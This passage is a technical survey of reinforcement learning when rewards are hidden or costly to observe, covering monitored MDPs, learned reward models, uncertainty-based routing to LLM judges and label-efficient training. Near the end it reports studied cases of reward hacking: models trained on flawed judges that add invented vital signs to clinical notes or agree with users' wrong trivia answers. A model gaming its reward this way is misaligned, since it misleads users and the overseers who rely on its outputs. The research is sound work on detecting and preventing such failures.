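The method of Kazemipour and colleagues extends *model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus*, which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2008. In the original, the agent estimates rewards and transitions from its records, adds a bonus of β/√N to the reward of each action it has tried N times, and plans as if the result were the true MDP. The bonus reflects the width of a confidence interval and shrinks with more attempts, from β/2 after four to β/10 after 100.

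The new method, *Monitored MBIE-EB*, has three bonuses: one for the environment's rewards, one for the monitor's rewards and one for the transitions. The first shrinks only when the agent sees the environment's reward, so it stays the same if that reward is permanently hidden. In the tests, an agent guided by these bonuses alone kept trying for rewards it could never see.

To prevent this, the agent assumes r_min for any environment reward it has never seen. But an agent that assumes the worst has little reason to try to observe the actual reward. Kazemipour and colleagues solve this problem by dividing the agent's time between two kinds of episode.

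In an *optimise* episode, the agent plans with the bonuses and the cautious assumption. In an *observe* episode, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards it hasn't seen before. Its invented reward for trying such a pair is an upper bound on the chance that the attempt will reveal the reward. After N attempts that all produced blanks, the bound is

1 − e^(−β/N),

where β now sets how confident the agent wants to be. If the true chance of seeing the reward is μ, the chance of N blanks in a row is (1 − μ)^N. With β = 3, the bound is the highest μ for which that many blanks would still occur 5 per cent of the time. It is 0.95 after one blank, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after 100. The agent gradually loses interest in a reward that never appears, but it doesn't give up after a little bad luck. A further bonus in observe episodes leads it to joint pairs it has seldom tried.

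When the agent must pay to see a reward, optimise episodes have the same weakness as other optimistic methods. The bonus for the environment's reward gives the agent no reason to pay for a second look at a noisy reward, so it will look again only because of the other bonuses or during observe episodes.

A schedule sets the target number of observe episodes. In the experiments, the target after k episodes was the logarithm of k to the base 1.005, which makes observe episodes of nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes and about 18 per cent of the first 10,000. The schedule ignores the penalty for monitoring and the possible value of the hidden rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when to stop observing is an optimal stopping problem, and that better solutions could improve the theory and the results.

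### What the sample bound depends on

Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first limit on how long an agent needs to learn in a monitored MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that number is

SAH / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ).

S and A are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, and H is the maximum length of an episode. The new quantity is ρ, the lowest chance of seeing a reward among those that the agent can see at all. Permanently hidden rewards don't affect ρ, so they don't make the bound infinite.

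This form of the bound applies when rewards are so hard to see that 1/ρ exceeds S. When they are easier to see, learning the transitions takes longer than learning the rewards, and the proof has S in place of 1/ρ.

No method can avoid the dependence on ρ. If the agent sees one reward in 20 attempts, collecting 100 rewards takes 2,000 attempts on average. The paper gives a lower bound for bandits that is also proportional to 1/ρ.

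The rest of the formula overestimates the number of steps by too much to be useful for planning. For River Swim with visible rewards, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 10¹⁷ steps, ignoring constants, while the experiments measured training in thousands of steps. Most of the excess comes from (1 − γ)⁵, which contributes a factor of ten billion.

The bound also counts steps and leaves out the penalties for monitoring. In some of the tests, each request carried a penalty of 0.2 and revealed the reward only 5 per cent of the time. The agent therefore incurred an average penalty of 4 for each reward it saw, more than it could earn in an episode of most of these tasks.

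### How it compared with the 2024 method

The main test was a grid called *Bottleneck*, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a treasure, 0.1 for gold and −10 for a snake. Several other cells also give −10, but their rewards are permanently hidden. The agent can press a button to turn on the monitor, which subtracts 0.2 from its total reward for each step it stays on. In one version, the monitor reveals every reward that isn't permanently hidden, and in the other it does so only one time in 20.

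Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the treasure in both versions, although it took much longer in the second. The 2024 method kept moving through the hidden cells. All its reward estimates started at random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and it never updated the estimates for those cells because it never observed their rewards.

This failure came largely from the starting values. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that the 2024 method also converges to a minimax-optimal policy if all its reward estimates start at the lowest possible value. They started it that way in further tests on Bottleneck, and the new method still did better. The gap was wider when the monitor had more states, because the 2024 method is designed to visit every joint pair equally often, even those that don't matter for the task.

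They also ran both methods on the 48 combinations from the 2024 experiments, where no reward is permanently hidden. The new method did significantly better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. They tuned its settings by hand for each environment, so it might do less well on an unfamiliar problem.

Removing parts of the method showed why it needs observe episodes. A version with the cautious assumption but no observe episodes did well on Bottleneck when the monitor was reliable, because a single visit shows whether a reward is visible. But when the monitor worked only one time in 20, this version gave up on rewards that it would have seen with more attempts.

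The agent also found the minimax-optimal policy in about 30 per cent fewer steps when it knew the rules of the unreliable button monitor from the start. It didn't have to learn which rewards were permanently hidden, so it could concentrate on places where it might see the reward. An agent in active reinforcement learning has this advantage by definition, because it knows the fee and knows that every request succeeds.

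Both methods keep a count for every state and action, which limits them to small problems.

### When to assume the worst

The cautious assumption makes sense when a hidden reward could be very negative and avoiding it reduces the return only slightly. In Bottleneck, with γ = 0.99, a shortcut that saved four steps on the way to the treasure would add at most 0.04 to the return. If a hidden cell on the shortcut gives a reward of either −10 or 0, the shortcut is worth taking only when the probability of −10 is below about 0.4 per cent.

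The cautious assumption makes much less sense when the worst outcome is only disappointing. Suppose the sanding robot's usual method succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a second method sands surfaces inside a sealed frame, which nobody can ever inspect. With a Beta(1,1) belief, the robot expects the second method to succeed half the time. Under the cautious assumption, it values that method at zero and keeps to the first, giving up an expected 0.3 successes per table, or 300 over 1,000 tables. It would make the same choice if the usual method succeeded only 1 per cent of the time.

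A Bayesian agent would choose the second method here, but it would be relying entirely on its prior and would never find out if that prior were wrong.

In a master's thesis on the same method, Alireza Kazemipour (2025) defends caution with the example of a robot that waters plants while its owner is away. The robot waters an unfamiliar plant a few times. If it gets no feedback, it treats the plant as a cactus and stops. Kazemipour considers this reasonable if watering a cactus is the worst possible outcome, since neglecting some other plant would be a mistake but not a catastrophe.

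That condition matters because a plant can also die of thirst. If the robot can't see the result of leaving the plant alone either, the cautious assumption gives both choices the same lowest value, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one.

Some loss is unavoidable when part of the reward stays hidden. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) studies a coding assistant that can learn from running its programs but can't be sure which algorithm the user had in mind. Learning can reduce only part of the paper's regret bound for Thompson sampling. The average reward approaches a ceiling at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of attempts, so four times as many attempts roughly halve the gap. More attempts don't raise the ceiling, which depends on how ambiguous the user's description is.

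An agent may still be able to infer a hidden reward from similar ones it has seen. The methods of 2024 and 2025 can't do this because they store each reward separately. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead trained a neural network to predict rewards in a simulated plant-watering task, so their agent could use feedback on one plant to predict the rewards for others. It would have missed this opportunity if it had assumed the worst about every unmonitored plant. The agent achieved nearly optimal results even in environments that count as unsolvable when each reward is learned separately.

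Such predictions can also be badly wrong. A robot that has had feedback only on plants that need water may also water a cactus. To guard against this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling use a less extreme form of caution. The agent samples N reward models and plans for the average of the k models that give its policy the lowest return. Setting k = N adds no caution, and a smaller k makes the agent more cautious.

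## 2025 and 2026: learned reward models and expensive judges

In a very large environment, an agent rarely sees the same state twice, so it can't rely on storing each reward separately. It has to predict unseen rewards from the ones it has seen, using a *learned reward model*, usually a neural network. It then has to decide when a prediction is good enough and when to pay to see the real reward.

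### A plant-watering robot

Mohammedalamen and Bowling designed a task on a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants, each fully dry, partly dry or wet. A robot earns 1 for watering a plant that needs it, and loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for watering the floor. At any step, it can give up 0.2 to see its reward. A table for this task would need to cover more than 10¹⁸ states.

The agent works like the earlier Reward Model method, but uses two neural networks instead of tables. One predicts rewards, and the other estimates the long-term value of each action, with and without a request.

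This agent soon learned to water the plants without asking to see its rewards. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero asked at every step, and one that learned only from visible rewards asked whenever it watered a plant. The plants start fully dry and need two waterings each, and about five more waterings become necessary over an episode of 100 steps. A perfect robot therefore earns about 21, and asking at every step would deduct 20 from that.

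Like the first agents tested on monitored MDPs, this one explores at random, without considering the penalty for a request. After about six million training steps, its performance fell and it began asking to see rewards again. The researchers suspect that its networks had lost some of their ability to adapt.

### Generalising too far

In a second version, the robot always sees its rewards in the left half of the room and never in the right half. The problem is formally unsolvable, but the robot watered plants almost equally well in both halves, because the plants look the same and the network predicted the same rewards for them.

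The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one reduces the reward by 1. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though its input distinguished cacti from other plants. It had never seen a reward for watering a cactus, so its prediction of that reward depended entirely on how the network happened to generalise.

In the last version, the robot could learn about ordinary plants and cacti in the left half, but the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. The input describes each kind of plant with three numbers, such as (1, 1, 0) for an ordinary plant and (0, 1, 1) for a cactus. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and used the k-of-N method, which plans for the worst k of N sampled models. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode in the right half.

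| Plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar, (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

With one reward model, the robot watered the unfamiliar plant about as often as the ordinary ones, perhaps because its description is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The 10-of-10 policy, which adds no caution, achieved most of the improvement, so that part came from using several models. Planning for the worst models further reduced how often the robot watered the unfamiliar plant, but it also watered ordinary plants less often. Watering the unfamiliar plant less is an improvement only if that plant doesn't need the water.

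Disagreement between reward models can also show where a real reward would be most informative. Developers of a language model can often get that reward, unlike the robot, which can't get one in the right half of the room.

### Cheap scores and expensive verdicts

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a language model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is trained on people's preferences between answers, but some of the answers it must score resemble few in its training data.

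A stronger language model can act as a judge, reasoning in writing before it gives a verdict. This is usually more accurate, but also slower and more expensive, which matters because a training run can need millions of verdicts. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on recordings of AI agents using computers. One judge got 69.7 per cent of the hard cases right and cost about $100 for one pass through the full test set. The best judge costing less than $3 got 57.0 per cent.

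In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model for most comparisons and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering.

Their reward model compares two answers instead of scoring each one separately. Preferences depend only on differences in score, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no preference. Two models that score answers separately could therefore give very different scores but rank the answers identically, and the difference in scores would look like uncertainty.

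For each comparison, the network turns the prompt and both answers into a list of numbers, φ. Its uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a constant and the matrix Σ summarises the training comparisons. The value of u is close to 1 for a comparison like many in the training data, and higher for an unfamiliar one. The method, called a *spectral-normalised Gaussian process*, needs only one network, whereas an ensemble needs several.

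This measure leaves out uncertainty that comes from two answers being about equally good. A judge would probably rate such a pair a tie, so paying for its verdict would be of little use.

Training then works as follows.

1. The language model writes four answers to a prompt, which form six pairs.
2. The reward model predicts the difference in reward for each pair and calculates u.
3. If u is at or below a fixed threshold, the prediction stands. Otherwise the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the program converts the verdict into a large difference or zero.
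4. The program averages each answer's differences from the other three. Training makes the answer more likely if this average is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### What the judge's verdicts add

Xu and colleagues first tested the routing on two sets of comparisons with known answers. They compared it with sending the judge the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
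|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5 per cent of pairs to the judge gave 86 per cent of the improvement from sending them all. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, so they used a larger share of the computing time than of the calls. Even with the same computing time, about 540 seconds, routing by uncertainty reached 90.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.1 per cent for random routing.

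Random routing is a realistic comparison because some systems use it. *Beyond Static Pipelines* (2026) trains a model to design workflows that turn questions into database queries. To save computing time, it randomly replaces some test runs with a language model's evaluation, using a fixed probability.

Routing helped much less when Xu and colleagues used it to train a language model. The table shows the model's win rates on two tests of general helpfulness. The AlpacaEval rates are adjusted for answer length.

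| Routing | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

On Arena-Hard, sending a random 6.4 per cent of pairs to the judge gave a worse result than never using the judge. Either chance differences between runs are about as large as the gains, or the judge's all-or-nothing verdicts don't combine well with the reward model's graded predictions. On a third test, MT-Bench, uncertainty routing raised the score only from 7.65 to 7.71 out of 10, even with the largest share of judge calls.

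### What a fixed threshold leaves out

This method applies a one-step threshold and doesn't solve the sequential problem. Like Wu and Sun's method, it ignores the cost of a query. The reward model doesn't learn from the judge's verdicts, so the system may query the judge about similar comparisons repeatedly. Xu and colleagues suggest training the reward model on those verdicts as a next step.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a method that chooses between several ways of checking an answer, each with a fixed cost that counts towards the loss it tries to minimise. The method doesn't train the model that writes the answers.

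Training also changes the answers the reward model compares. If they become less familiar, u should rise and more of them should go to the judge, which improves accuracy but raises the cost. A wrong prediction with a low u is more dangerous, because it never goes to the judge. Training may then push the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes this weakness in reward models trained on fixed data. The accuracy tests above can't detect it, because their answers don't come from a model trained to score well.

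*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a related system in which a cheap judge passes a comparison to GPT-6 when its own preference isn't strong enough. On RewardBench, the combination was right 93.8 per cent of the time at 26 per cent of GPT-6's fee, compared with 92.5 per cent for GPT-6 alone. On a harder test, the cheap judge sent 65 per cent of pairs to GPT-6, and the system saved only a third of the fee. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that this routing works less well on pairs designed to mislead a judge through their style.

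### Buying answers to maths problems

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to solve maths problems while rationing labels, which are the problems' correct answers. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and without a label, training rewards the attempts that give the most common answer. This works at first, but training also reinforces wrong answers when they are the most common, and performance eventually collapses.

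The CARE method estimates how much a label would change the training update. Each update depends on eight numbers, one per attempt, which measure how much better or worse the attempt did than average. The program rescales these numbers to have a standard deviation of 1. The value of a label is the distance between the eight numbers calculated with the label and those calculated from the majority vote.

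- If the other three are right, the label reverses the update. The distance is 2√8, or about 5.7, the largest possible.
- If the other three are also wrong, the label cancels the update, and the distance is √8, or about 2.8.

If the majority is right, the distance is zero and the label is worth nothing for this update.

CARE has to predict this distance before it requests the label. One small network estimates whether the majority is right, and CARE uses the majority vote for the problems where this seems most likely. A second network predicts the distance for the rest. CARE requests labels for the 20 per cent of the batch with the largest predicted distances and drops the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests for language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

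| Labels used | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, most varied answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, largest true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE even beat a method that was given the true distances in advance. That method used the majority vote for every unlabelled problem, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones, so part of CARE's advantage comes from dropping problems rather than from choosing well which ones to label. The choice still matters, because CARE did worse when it picked the problems to label at random from the doubtful ones.

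CARE is also a one-step method. It uses the same share of its labeling budget on every batch and counts only a label's benefit to the current update, although the label also improves the two networks' later predictions. CARE retrains both networks as the language model changes, but every new label comes from a problem where the first network had low confidence in the majority answer. If that network becomes wrongly confident about other problems, it will get no labels on them to correct the error.

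### Learning from the model's latest answers

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, collect new preferences throughout training to keep the reward model up to date. For each prompt, their language model generates 16 answers. A reward model with 100 small networks attached predicts which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the program selects the pair where the predictions vary most for feedback. In one example, it would select "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

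After every 64 preferences, the program updates both the reward model and the language model. With fewer than 20,000 preferences, it matched a standard method that used 200,000 preferences about the original model's answers. Some of the gain came from the frequent updates, since a version that picked pairs at random also did much better than the standard method. The researchers project that a million preferences would match a billion under the standard method, but this relies on extrapolating the standard method's curve that far. A larger language model, rather than people, gave the preferences.

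The program selects each question for the immediate information it would provide and submits one for every prompt, so it never decides whether a question is worth its price. It handles changes in the language model better because the preferences it collects always concern recent answers. However, the 100 networks share most of the reward model. If the shared part can't distinguish two answers, all the networks will agree and the program won't select that pair.

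### Labelling the mistakes that training will find

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead try to anticipate how training will change the model, because labelling the current model's typical outputs can miss rare mistakes that the judge overrates and that training will make common. Experts label a fixed number of outputs, and the researchers use those labels to correct a cheap judge before the final training begins.

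They prove that the trained model's regret, compared with training on the true reward, is at most

(β/2) × C × Var(h − r).

Here β is the strength of the training, h is the true reward and r is the corrected judge's reward. The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the kinds of output the experts label. C measures how much more common any output could become after training than it is among the labelled outputs. If an invented detail could appear in half the trained model's outputs but appears in only one in 1,000 labelled outputs, C is at least 500.

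Their method, *envelope sampling*, minimizes the largest possible C. It starts with a version of the model trained on the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to that version's rarer outputs when choosing what to label.

In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes and the judge rewarded complete ones, even if they contained invented vital signs. Another language model, standing in for the expert, labelled eight notes. Before training, 1.6 per cent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. This share rose to 19.8 per cent after training with a judge corrected on typical notes, but fell to 1.0 per cent when envelope sampling was used instead.

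In a second experiment, a judge rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong answers to trivia questions. The model's error rate was originally 3.1 per cent. Training still raised it above 33 per cent after 256 labels on typical answers, but the error rate was 2.1 per cent with the same number of labels from envelope sampling.

Envelope sampling doesn't solve the sequential problem either, since the number of labels is fixed and the experts provide them all before the final training. It doesn't depend on the judge's uncertainty, so it can find mistakes that the judge makes confidently. But it assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge usually can't be checked.
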